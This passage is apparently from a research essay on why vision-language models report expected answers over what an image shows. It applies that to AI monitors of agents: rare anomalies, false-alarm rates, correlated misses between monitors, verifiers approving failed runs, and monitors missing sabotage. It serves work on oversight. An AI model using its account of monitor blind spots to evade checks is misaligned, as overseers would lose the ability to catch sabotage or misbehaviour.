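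The encoder's output therefore differed between the two kinds of picture, but it did not necessarily contain a count of the legs. The probe only had to separate two groups, and it could learn any consistent difference from thousands of labelled examples. The five-legged animals had probably been through an extra round of editing, which may have left traces the probe could detect. The probe was still 95.98 per cent accurate on pictures cropped to the legs, so it did not depend on the background, but the crops would still contain any editing traces in the legs.

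Cropping the pictures to the legs made the complete model answer "four" less often, for 78.30 per cent of them, but its accuracy fell to 41.95 per cent. If half of the test pictures showed five legs, it got at most about 14 per cent of those right. The model apparently could not count legs even with the rest of the animal removed, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models that count better.

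For medical images, the evidence suggests that information is lost in the encoder. Mayer and colleagues ran their 200 images of typical and atypical anatomy through the encoders of two open models and averaged the patches of each image into one embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The embeddings clustered by body region, and atypical images usually lay close to typical images of the same body part. For nine of the ten most common questions, the closest typical-atypical pair was closer together than the median pair of typical images. Mayer and colleagues conclude that poor visual representation may contribute to the errors, alongside learned expectations.

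That comparison may understate the separation, because it compares the closest of many pairs with a median. The most common question, about the lungs, had 256 pairs of a typical and an atypical image. The closest pair could be very close even if most of the atypical images lay well apart from the typical ones. Mayer and colleagues also warn that averaging the patches may dilute a small abnormality.

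The results for legs and anatomy are compatible. A distance between embeddings depends on all 4,096 numbers, and most of the difference between two X-rays probably comes from the patient, the position and the machine. A probe learns to ignore those differences and use only the numbers that vary with the fact it is trained to detect. An extra finger could therefore be easy for a probe to detect and still have little effect on the distance. Mayer and colleagues did not train a probe, and 100 atypical images spread over 34 questions would be too few to train one.

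### Does the evidence reach the answer?

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, which the models sometimes called yellow. Linear probes could already recover the colour a tenth of the way through the language model's layers, with an AUC above 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes worked almost equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". In most models, the difference in internal state between a blue banana and a yellow one was also about as large before wrong answers as before right ones.

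This is good evidence that a model can register a colour and still report the expected one. Two correlations in the paper are less informative. Success correlated strongly with the gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" (0.847) and only weakly with the size of the internal difference (0.198). The paper counts an answer as a success when "blue" has the higher final score, so the gap almost restates the outcome.

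In another experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the internal states from a run on the yellow banana and inserted them into a run on the blue one. Between 60 and 84 per cent of the answers changed from the visible colour to the expected one. Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, and replacing only the text tokens had almost none, so the answer depends on the image tokens. But the model may answer "yellow" because the inserted states carry visual information from the yellow banana, so the experiment can't show how an expectation overrides contrary evidence.

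In counting tasks, Alzahrani and colleagues measured how strongly the last position, which produces the answer, attended to the parts the model was supposed to count. On altered pictures, this attention was 35.2 per cent stronger when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6 per cent stronger for Gemma-3-4B. The researchers conclude that the models have the evidence but underuse it.

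Some of this difference could come from the pictures. Models make most errors when a part is missing, and the place where a leg used to be may contain little to attend to. Comparing only pictures with added parts would help rule this out. But Alzahrani and colleagues found that artificially increasing attention to the parts corrects some answers, so low attention probably causes some of the errors.

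Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence from the pixels to the answer in pictures such as one of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They measured the margin, which is the logit for "eagle" minus the logit for "parrot". A drop of 1 in the margin divides the odds of "eagle" over "parrot" by about 2.7. Blurring only the contradicting object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, depending on the model, while greying out an equally large area elsewhere in the picture changed it by at most 0.13. The evidence against the expectation is therefore concentrated in the object.

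Inside the language model, this evidence moves from the image tokens to the last position between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through the layers. In most of the models, a small set of attention heads, mostly in later layers, then writes it into the answer. The models use the same route when the picture and the expectation agree, so they seem to have no separate process for conflicts. Disabling 20 of these heads reversed between 2 and 25 per cent of the answers that had followed the image. Strengthening the heads corrected at most a third of the answers that had followed the expectation. In the remaining cases, either the evidence was too weak by the time it reached these heads or other parts of the network outweighed it.

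*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for ordinary questions, in which early layers encode the image, middle layers combine it with the text, and late layers answer mostly from the combined result. If this is right, a detail that the middle layers leave out is unlikely to affect the answer.

### What triggers the expectation?

A model has to recognise a dog before it can recall that dogs have four legs, so making the subject harder to recognise should reduce the error. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds from their pictures. They cropped the animal pictures to the legs, which removed most of the animal as well. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points, to 38 per cent, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, to 35 per cent.

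The bias rate fell about twice as far as accuracy rose, because the models often replaced the expected answer with another wrong one. Answers that were neither right nor expected increased from about 7 to 27 per cent. Without a familiar subject to rely on, the models often miscounted. Evidently, some of their expected answers to the original pictures came in cases where they would have miscounted anyway, and others in cases where they could have counted correctly.

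Cropping also makes the remaining parts larger in the image the model receives. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided this by keeping the counted parts sharp and the same size while heavily blurring everything else. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points on average, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. Much of the larger gain from removing backgrounds may therefore have come from the closer view. The two studies used different models and pictures, though, and a blurred bird may still be recognisable from its sharp legs.

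Cropping can make results worse for other kinds of question. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped pictures to the contradicting object, seven of the nine open models they tested followed the image significantly less often, by 4.5 to 13.4 points. For example, a picture cropped to an eagle no longer shows that the eagle is on a pirate's shoulder. Counting legs doesn't depend on the surroundings.

Naming the subject has a smaller effect than showing it. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe logo, accuracy fell by 4.49 points. In CounterCount, removing the name from the question changed almost nothing, because the models could still recognise the subject from the picture. Printing the name may reinforce that recognition. Vo and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the bias comes from training on text, but a printed name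 could have this effect whether the model learned the usual number from text or from pictures.

An expectation can also come directly from the prompt. Mayer and colleagues told three models that an image was likely to show atypical anatomy, gave them the atypical answer, and asked them to answer differently only if they saw direct evidence against it. For the atypical images, the stated answer was correct. For the typical images, it was wrong. This reversed the usual gap for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only narrowed it for Llama 4 Maverick:

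| | Atypical images: correct, original prompt (%) | Atypical images: correct, reversed prompt (%) | Typical images: correct, original prompt (%) | Typical images: correct, reversed prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44 | 95 | 80 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 82 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 50 | 67 | 57 |

The prompt contained the answer for atypical images, so the improvement on them is not evidence of better vision. The decline on typical images is more informative. Both prompts came with the same ordinary anatomy, but a false statement about it almost halved GPT-5's accuracy. Either GPT-5 based many of its original answers on little visual evidence, or it followed the user's statement despite having good evidence.

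GPT-5 followed the image instead of the usual expectation on 44 per cent of the atypical images, and instead of a false statement in the prompt on 42 per cent of the typical ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 40 and 43 per cent. Perhaps these models follow the image in about four cases out of ten, whichever answer they are led to expect. The similarity may also be a coincidence, because an expectation stated in a prompt may not be as strong as a learned one, and Llama 4 Maverick's figures (41 and 57 per cent) are further apart.

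Mayer and colleagues also asked two models to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other part instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7 per cent of the typical images and 9.9 per cent of the atypical ones. For the atypical images, it mostly drew the expected number. So the error occurs even when the model doesn't state a number, though it could still arise in the language model, which writes the coordinates of the boxes as text.

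### Attention heads that carry stored knowledge

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how stored knowledge enters a model's answer. They showed pictures of recoloured objects to five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters and asked two questions about each picture. For a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", and the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red". They examined each model's internal workings only on pictures for which it had answered both questions correctly.

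To find the parts of the network that decide between the two answers, they used activation patching. They ran a model on the "here" question and saved the output of one attention head at the last position. Then they ran it on the "usually" question, with the same picture, and replaced that head's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from "red" towards "blue", the head carries information that matters to the choice. They scored each head as follows:

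restoration score = (patched − target) ÷ (source − target)

Each term is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The source is the run that supplied the saved output, and the target is the receiving run before the replacement. Suppose "red" leads by 4 in the target and trails by 6 in the source. If the replacement leaves "red" trailing by 1, the score is (−1 − 4) ÷ (−6 − 4) = 0.5, so this one head accounts for half the difference between the runs.

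The researchers did this for every head, in both directions. Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Some of these heads mainly control which information reaches the answer, and a few late ones produce the colour word itself.

Patching shows that a head can change an answer. To test whether the model needs these heads, Lietzow and colleagues ablated them, which means setting the heads' outputs to zero. When they disabled the heads that promote the stored answer, 68 to 96 per cent of answers to the "usually" question switched to the colour in the picture, while only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of answers to the "here" question changed. Answering from stored knowledge therefore depends on a few heads that the models hardly need for reporting what they see.

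The result extends beyond colour. On a small set of odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the same procedure found most of the same heads. Ablation again affected stored knowledge more than vision, but the difference was smaller than for colour, and each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar division using unfinished sentences. A model completes "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon", but tends to say "sun" if it is also given a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 attention heads that most favoured the picture's answer gave about 61 per cent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 per cent for the 20 that most favoured the stored answer. The MLP blocks tended to favour stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues found that these blocks played a weaker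 and less consistent role, and think they amplify stored knowledge after the attention heads have selected it.

The ablation does not yet show that the same heads make a model say that a five-legged dog has four legs. It mainly changed answers to a question that asked for stored knowledge, whereas the question about the dog asks what is in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their method may partly detect how a model handles two different prompts. They also selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed. Disabling those heads changed between 1.8 and 40.6 per cent of the answers about the visible colour, so in some models vision also depends heavily on a few heads.

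### Why do colour and counting give opposite results?

Lietzow and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the evidence from counting. When they asked for an object's usual colour but showed it in another colour, the models were right only 18 to 56 per cent of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the picture instead of the one they had learned to expect. When the picture showed the usual colour, the models were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time.

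Other studies also found that models usually follow the picture in cases like this. In the test with unfinished sentences, the two models preferred the stored answer for only about a quarter of the pictures. Even Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who set out to explain failures, found that models favoured the visible colour over the expected one in 58 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Their disagreement with Lietzow and colleagues is therefore mostly about which cases need explaining. The main difference is between questions about colour, which models usually answer from the picture, and questions about the number of legs, which they usually answer from expectation.

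One possible explanation is that the contradicting evidence isn't salient enough. Most of the image patches that cover a blue strawberry show blue, whereas a fifth leg covers only a few patches and the other four legs look normal. Vankadaru and DuTell found some support for this in the four models they tested, where shrinking the contradicting object to half its size lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08. But enlarging the object did not raise the margin, so size seems to matter only up to a point. Salience also can't easily explain the errors in CounterCount, where many of the edits are large and obvious.

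Another possible reason is that models have trouble locating the relevant parts of the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested pictures that reversed the usual sizes of two objects and asked which was bigger. A model has to find both objects to answer from the picture. Five of the seven smaller models followed the picture less often than they did for colour, but the other two followed it more often. The models' agreement dropped to about half when the question asked which object was smaller, so they may have reacted to the word "bigger" more than to the picture. This test therefore cannot settle whether locating parts is the problem.

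Counting also takes more steps than naming a colour. A model can read "blue" from almost any patch of the strawberry, but no single patch shows that an animal has five legs. The model has to find the legs, keep them separate and add them up. If it fails to produce a count, it has no strong evidence against the usual number. This would explain why models gave so many wrong numbers other than the usual one once the background was gone. It would also explain how a probe could separate four-legged from five-legged animals when the complete model could not count their legs.

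This explanation seems the most likely, but none of these studies compares colour and counting in the same models with edits of the same size. To separate the possibilities, researchers could paint one of a dog's legs blue and ask the model what colour that leg is. The model would have to locate a small part but not count anything.

### How training allows the shortcut

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at the image when the question already suggests the answer. Training reduces a model's loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best model that uses the image has an average loss of H(A | Q, V), which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are known. The best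 model that ignores the image has an average loss of H(A | Q). The cost of ignoring the image is the difference:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image helps predict the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and a model that ignores the image is almost optimal.

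Suppose the training data contain many pictures of dogs, each with the question of how many legs the dog has, and the answer is four for 999 of every 1,000 pictures and three for the other. A model that ignores the picture and gives "four" a probability of 99.9 per cent has an average loss of about 0.011 bits, while a model that counts perfectly has a loss of zero. If the question is instead about the colour of a car, and four colours are equally common, a model that ignores the picture has an average loss of at least 2 bits, about 175 times as much. Training therefore rewards a model far more for looking at the colour of cars than for counting the legs of dogs.

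The formula describes a model that ignores the image completely, but a model has to use the image to know that it shows a dog. The same reasoning applies to a model that uses the image only to identify its subject, S. The additional loss is then I(A; V | Q, S), which is also tiny when nearly every dog in the data has four legs. Such a model would behave as Alzahrani and colleagues describe, recognising the subject quickly and then recalling the usual number.

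None of this proves that training will produce such a model, because counting still has a slightly lower loss. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests a reason why training might still lead to the shortcut. The language model has usually been trained on a lot of text before it receives any images, so it can already predict many answers from the question. This leaves little error for the visual part to learn from, a problem known as gradient starvation. This explanation is a hypothesis about how training proceeds and does not follow from the formula.

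It is also unclear how often real training questions give away their answers. The paper tested five commercial models on questions from ten areas, and at least one of them answered 46.1 per cent of the questions correctly without the image. Any single model would score lower, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The image improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one area but by 77.3 in another. These figures come from test questions, so they give only a rough idea of what the training questions are like.

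Training never includes questions whose images are missing, so the loss does not depend on how a model answers them. The paper assumes that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question. If it does, that would explain why Gemini-3-Pro mostly reported disease, since people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

If the argument about the loss is right, adding more pictures of ordinary dogs will not help, because counting would still bring as little benefit as before. This prediction fits Rassekh's results on mirrored CT scans, where far more training data did not help either, although those systems contain no language model.

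## Why does this matter for AI monitors that look for anomalies?

Nearly all the cases a monitor reads are ordinary, and in those the expected answer is the right one. A monitor that reported what it expected would therefore pass almost any routine accuracy check, but its errors would be in the rare cases it was installed to catch.

The counting results of Alzahrani and colleagues can illustrate how well such a fault would hide. Suppose that a monitor had the average accuracy they measured, 91.6 per cent on ordinary cases and 49.5 per cent on anomalous ones, and that one case in 1,000 was an anomaly. Its overall accuracy would be:

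0.999 × 91.6 + 0.001 × 49.5 = 91.56 per cent

This monitor would misreport half of all anomalies, yet its overall accuracy would be only 0.04 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary cases. Its overall accuracy would be 91.61 per cent if it got every anomaly right and 91.51 per cent if it got every one wrong. These figures are illustrative. They come from models counting legs, wheels and ears in pictures, and nobody has measured a monitor with these rates.

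Vo and colleagues found more extreme yes-or-no scores. A monitor with those scores would be right 99.9 per cent of the time overall but still miss three in four anomalies.

A monitor can misreport an anomaly and still catch it. If a model says that a five-legged dog has six legs, the count is wrong but still unusual enough to attract attention. In CounterCount, 39.1 per cent of the answers on altered pictures gave the usual count, and a monitor would miss only these. Every wrong count on an ordinary picture would also look unusual, and so would be a false alarm. In a million cases that included 1,000 anomalies, such a monitor would flag 609 of the anomalies and about 84,000 ordinary cases, so only one alert in 139 would be real.

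Checking a random sample of a monitor's reports would not reveal the fault either, unless the sample was very large. A company needs roughly 96 anomalies to estimate a miss rate of about half to within 10 percentage points. If one case in 1,000 is an anomaly, people would have to check about 96,000 cases by hand to find that many. Companies therefore have to create test anomalies, such as the synthetic attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

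### Few anomalies, many false alarms

A monitor's alerts are also less reliable when anomalies are rare. In *StepShield*, a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, a language model acting as judge flagged 95.4 per cent of the bad runs and 5.6 per cent of the others. Bad runs made up 8.1 per cent of the test, so about 60 per cent of the alerts were correct (*StepShield*, 2026). If only one run in 1,000 were bad and the judge's two rates stayed the same, about one alert in 60 would be correct.

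*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem for detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9 per cent of the time. When it was set to catch about 80 per cent of attacks, and 2 per cent of runs were attacks, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At one attack per 1,000 runs, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be true. It flagged 12 per cent of plainly harmless runs and 39 per cent of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, so its false alert rate also depended on the mix of harmless runs.

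*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an unethical action before it happens. It assumes that 8 per cent of cases are bad, a figure borrowed from the share of malicious requests among user queries. Even at that fairly high rate, no model had both few misses and reliable alerts.

The rate inside an AI company is probably much lower. OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 of them, or at most one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from staff deliberately testing the system. None triggered an alert at the highest level. The *StepShield* judge flags 5.6 per cent of harmless runs, so it would have raised at least half a million false alerts on the same traffic.

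OpenAI's monitor must therefore either separate good sessions from bad ones far better or require much stronger evidence before raising an alert. Requiring stronger evidence would make it miss more bad sessions, just as people miss more rare targets when they require stronger evidence. We can't tell from the published figures which of the two the monitor does. OpenAI says that the monitor caught every case that its employees reported independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

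GovAI also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned model might attempt. This matters especially if monitors rely on expectations, because a monitor could easily catch a synthetic attack that looks like a textbook example and still miss an unfamiliar one. The radiologist who expected fractures to appear as dark lines made a similar mistake with a fracture that appeared as a bright line.

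### Why a monitor should pass on its evidence

A monitor can weigh the evidence perfectly and still lose important information by reporting only a verdict. Suppose that the prior odds of an anomaly are 1 to 10,000 and that something in the log is 1,000 times more probable if there is an anomaly than if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1/10

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of about 9 per cent. "Normal" is the more likely answer, so a monitor that has to choose between two labels should give it. But the case is about 900 times more likely than average to be an anomaly, and a reader of the report can't tell that from the word "normal".

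At a probability of 1 in 11, a case is worth checking if missing the anomaly would be more than 11 times as bad as losing the time a check takes. A few minutes of a reviewer's time is well spent if the anomaly might be an agent sabotaging safety research.

A reviewer who has other information also needs the evidence. Suppose that an independent source, such as a record of network traffic, also favours an anomaly by 1,000 to 1. Together, the two sources give odds of 100 to 1 that something is wrong, a probability of 99 per cent. If each source passed on only its verdict, the reviewer would receive two reports of "normal".

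Having the monitor report a probability instead of a verdict solves only part of this problem, because the probability already reflects how rare anomalies are. A reviewer who receives odds of 1 to 10 and multiplies them by the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 counts that rarity twice and arrives at 1 to 100,000. A second model that filters the first one's alerts could make the same mistake. The monitor should therefore report the strength of the evidence separately from how common anomalies are.

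Models are unlikely to state the strength of evidence accurately. In the test by Vo and colleagues, they reported 91 per cent confidence on average while getting most answers wrong. A model that gives evidence half its proper weight, in the sense used by Barua and colleagues, would treat 1,000 to 1 as about 32 to 1, and its probability estimate would be 0.3 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Asking for the observation itself, such as the line in which an agent switched off a backup, is safer because someone else can then weigh it. This doesn't help if the model missed the observation or reported the usual one instead.

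### When monitors share an expectation

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious precaution. If each of two monitors misses half of all anomalies and their misses are independent, both will miss the same anomaly 25 per cent of the time. If they miss exactly the same anomalies, the figure remains 50 per cent and the second monitor adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the miss rate of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their misses:

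share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two models have learned from similar data that dogs have four legs, both will probably report four legs for the same picture of a dog. Nobody has published a measurement of this correlation for monitors watching real agents, but two studies measured it for models that judge text.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two monitors each missed half of all anomalies and their misses were this strongly correlated, both would miss the same 39 per cent of anomalies.

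With more judges, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes contained about as much information as votes from 3.5 independent judges. This does not mean that three or four of the judges would do as well as all ten.

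Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even larger loss with nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All of them were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

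These shared errors may not come from a shared expectation. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Also, in about half of the mistakes that all nine models made, the models reported a contradiction, which was the right answer for only 16.5 per cent of items. A shared habit of reporting the common case would have led to mistakes that favoured the more common answers.

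Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer did share more errors, but also that more accurate models had more correlated errors. The correlation between strong and weak models' errors was only 0.07. However, a majority vote of six strong and five weak judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges from different companies.

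Agreement between monitors is also no sign that they are right. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, checks that look for contradictions fail when every model makes the same consistent error. And a second monitor adds work for the reviewer even if it catches nothing new. If two monitors each independently flag 5.6 per cent of ordinary cases, and a reviewer reads whatever either one flags, the reviewer reads 10.9 per cent of ordinary cases, nearly twice as many as with one monitor.

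### Findings left out under a narrow task

The calculations so far use rates from other tasks. Tests that give a model a job similar to a monitor's provide more direct evidence. Shin ran two main studies of what a model leaves out when it has a narrow task.

The first used 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule along with a dangerous finding that nobody had asked about, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four models for all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous one practically every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often left it out. (A third instruction told the models to report only the nodule, and none of them mentioned anything else. That omission is plain obedience.)

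The second study was the rib-counting test, with a yellow star pasted onto 12 chest images. Asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. The table shows how often they mentioned each item while doing the narrow task:

| | Dangerous finding reported during nodule work-up (%) | Star reported while counting ribs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 0 |
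| GPT-4o | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53 | 50 |

The models completed the nodule work-up in 91 per cent of cases, so they would have scored highly on a test of the work-up alone. Newer and stronger models differed just as much from one another. On 24 of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83 per cent of the time. GPT-5 never reported it, although it gave only nine usable answers to the work-up request.

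Short answers may be part of the cause. Requests with a single question about the nodule produced replies averaging 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and nearly all of the short replies left out the finding. With more questions, the replies grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the finding again, but the OpenAI models still did not.

Shin then gave the original description and the incomplete report to a second model with an open instruction to look for critical omissions. The second model identified the missing finding in all 24 cases. It also raised an alert in 3 of 24 cases where nothing critical was missing. With only 24 cases, however, the true miss rate could be as high as 12 per cent. The scenarios also stated each finding in words, which makes a finding much easier to notice than an odd step in a long log.

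None of these models was working as a monitor, but the study is relevant because monitors also have narrow tasks. A monitor told to look for stolen data might report on that carefully but leave out sabotage in the same transcript. Shin's results make that plausible, though the good performance of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that the omission depends on how a model was trained. The studies were small, two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays, and language models judged the answers.

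### Verifiers that approve failed work

A verifier's job is closer to a monitor's, because it reads a record of what an agent did. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, gave 14 models about 1,300 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Each record was a sequence of screenshots and actions, and the models had to say whether the agent had completed its task. Scripts supplied with the tasks determined the right answers.

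The verifiers accepted most of the successful runs but also many of the failed ones, a tendency that Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain type. It searched for the product and put the first result in the basket without comparing prices or paying, and the verifier approved. In another, a verifier approved an answer that nothing in the record supported. The verifiers also wrote reasoning that justified these verdicts.

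Repeating the judgement hardly helped. On the web tasks, a verifier that reasoned step by step detected 47 per cent of failures, compared with 48 per cent for a majority vote over several attempts. Voting can correct occasional errors, but not errors the model makes about half the time or more.

The remedy proposed by Andrade and colleagues has two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should look like. It then reads the whole record and judges it against its own description. The table gives the results for five of the models:

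| Verifier | Failures detected, one step (%) | Failures detected, two steps (%) | Successes accepted, one step (%) | Successes accepted, two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34 | 51 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

Every model detected more failures with the second method, but most also rejected a few more successes. Some of those rejections may be fair, because the scripts accept an agent that happens to pick the cheapest product without checking. An agent completed 45 per cent of the web tasks alone, 46 per cent when an ordinary verifier supervised it and 54 per cent with the two-step verifier. The two-step version used 2.2 times as much text as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier.

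Agreement bias does more damage when more runs fail. On the desktop tasks, only 22 per cent of runs succeeded, and an ordinary step-by-step verifier accepted 97 per cent of the successes and 37 per cent of the failures. Out of 100 runs, it would approve about 21 successes and 29 failures, so most of its approvals would be wrong. With the two-step method, about 15 of 35 approvals would be wrong.

Agreement bias may not be a case of reporting what is expected. If the verifiers had relied on how often these agents succeed, they would have tended to judge the desktop runs as failures, since 78 per cent of them failed. The verifiers may have learned from their training data that a record of someone doing a task usually ends with the task done. They may also have learned to be agreeable, since training rewards answers that please people. Andrade and colleagues mention the second possibility but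 test neither.

The remedy works by asking the model what it expects, which it can then compare with the run. Perhaps an expectation does less harm when the model has to state it separately from what it observes.

### Miss rates and false alarms for misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested monitors on misbehaviour itself. Their benchmark contains 3,010 cases, in which each request appears once with a bad response and once with an acceptable one. The bad responses are open violations of safety rules or permissions, wrong answers that the model gave because of a hint in the prompt, and attempts to exploit a loophole in the grading.

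Among 22 models, the share of bad responses missed ranged from under 10 per cent to about 70 per cent. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54). Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the monitor to quote its evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour. They give detailed results for four models:

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only (%) | Missed, evidence required (%) | False alarms, verdict only (%) | False alarms, evidence required (%) |
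|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 13 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 7 | 36 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 20 | 39 | 36 |

If a monitor flagged cases at random, its miss rate and false-alarm rate would add up to 100 per cent, so a lower sum means a better monitor. Requiring evidence lowered the sum for Qwen3-14B from 69 to 56 per cent. It raised the sum for the other three models, which flagged more cases without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

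This does not count against the earlier argument for passing on evidence, because the prompt asked for quotations only when the monitor reported misbehaviour, and told it to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. The monitor would still have labelled a case with a 9 per cent chance of being an anomaly as normal, and attached no evidence. A fair test would ask the monitor to quote the most suspicious passage in every transcript, whatever its verdict.

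Half of the cases in the benchmark are bad. Bad cases would be much rarer in real use, so the false-alarm rates would matter far more. If one response in 1,000 were bad, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at its verdict-only rates, would raise more than 400 alerts for every correct one.

Monitors most often missed wrong answers adopted because of a hint, and they raised few false alarms in this group. Qwen3-14B missed 49 per cent of these wrong answers and falsely flagged only 14 per cent of the acceptable ones. This pattern would fit monitors that tended to judge cases normal when nothing looked openly wrong. But many of these cases were maths and science questions, and a monitor that cannot solve the problem cannot detect the error.

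Training a monitor on known misbehaviour mainly helped it catch the same kind of misbehaviour. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model on insecure code and other rule violations in programs, its miss rate for those violations fell from 59 per cent to zero, but its miss rate for programs that exploited a loophole rose to 86 per cent. Similarly, probes in human search helped most with the targets they resembled.

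### Surveillance footage and the default to "normal"

The clearest case of a model that answers "normal" by default comes from video. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could detect anomalous human behaviour in clips of one to three seconds, cut from two standard collections of surveillance footage. With general instructions, the model usually detected fewer than 10 per cent of the anomalous clips in the first collection, and with some prompts fewer than 3 per cent. The clips it did flag were nearly always anomalous.

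The researchers then added a list of the anomalies to look for, such as fighting and theft. Detection in the first collection rose to as much as 53 per cent, and about 81 per cent of the alerts with that prompt were correct. In the second collection, which has sharper images, the best result was 34 per cent. The list did not change the footage, so the model must have been able to detect at least some of the events it had previously labelled normal.

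The model raised few alerts and nearly all were correct, which is what a strong prior in favour of "normal" would produce. But its original answers may have reflected a different definition of an anomaly more than an oversight. Yao and colleagues note that what counts as an anomaly depends on the place, since running is normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. The model may have learned from the list which events the makers of the collection considered anomalous. The study also tested only one small model.

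Naming the target helped in Yao and colleagues' study, but in Shin's studies it made models leave out everything else. These results are compatible because Yao and colleagues tested only anomalies on their list, so they could not have seen whether the list reduced reports of others. A list probably improves detection of the anomalies it names and may reduce reports of the rest.

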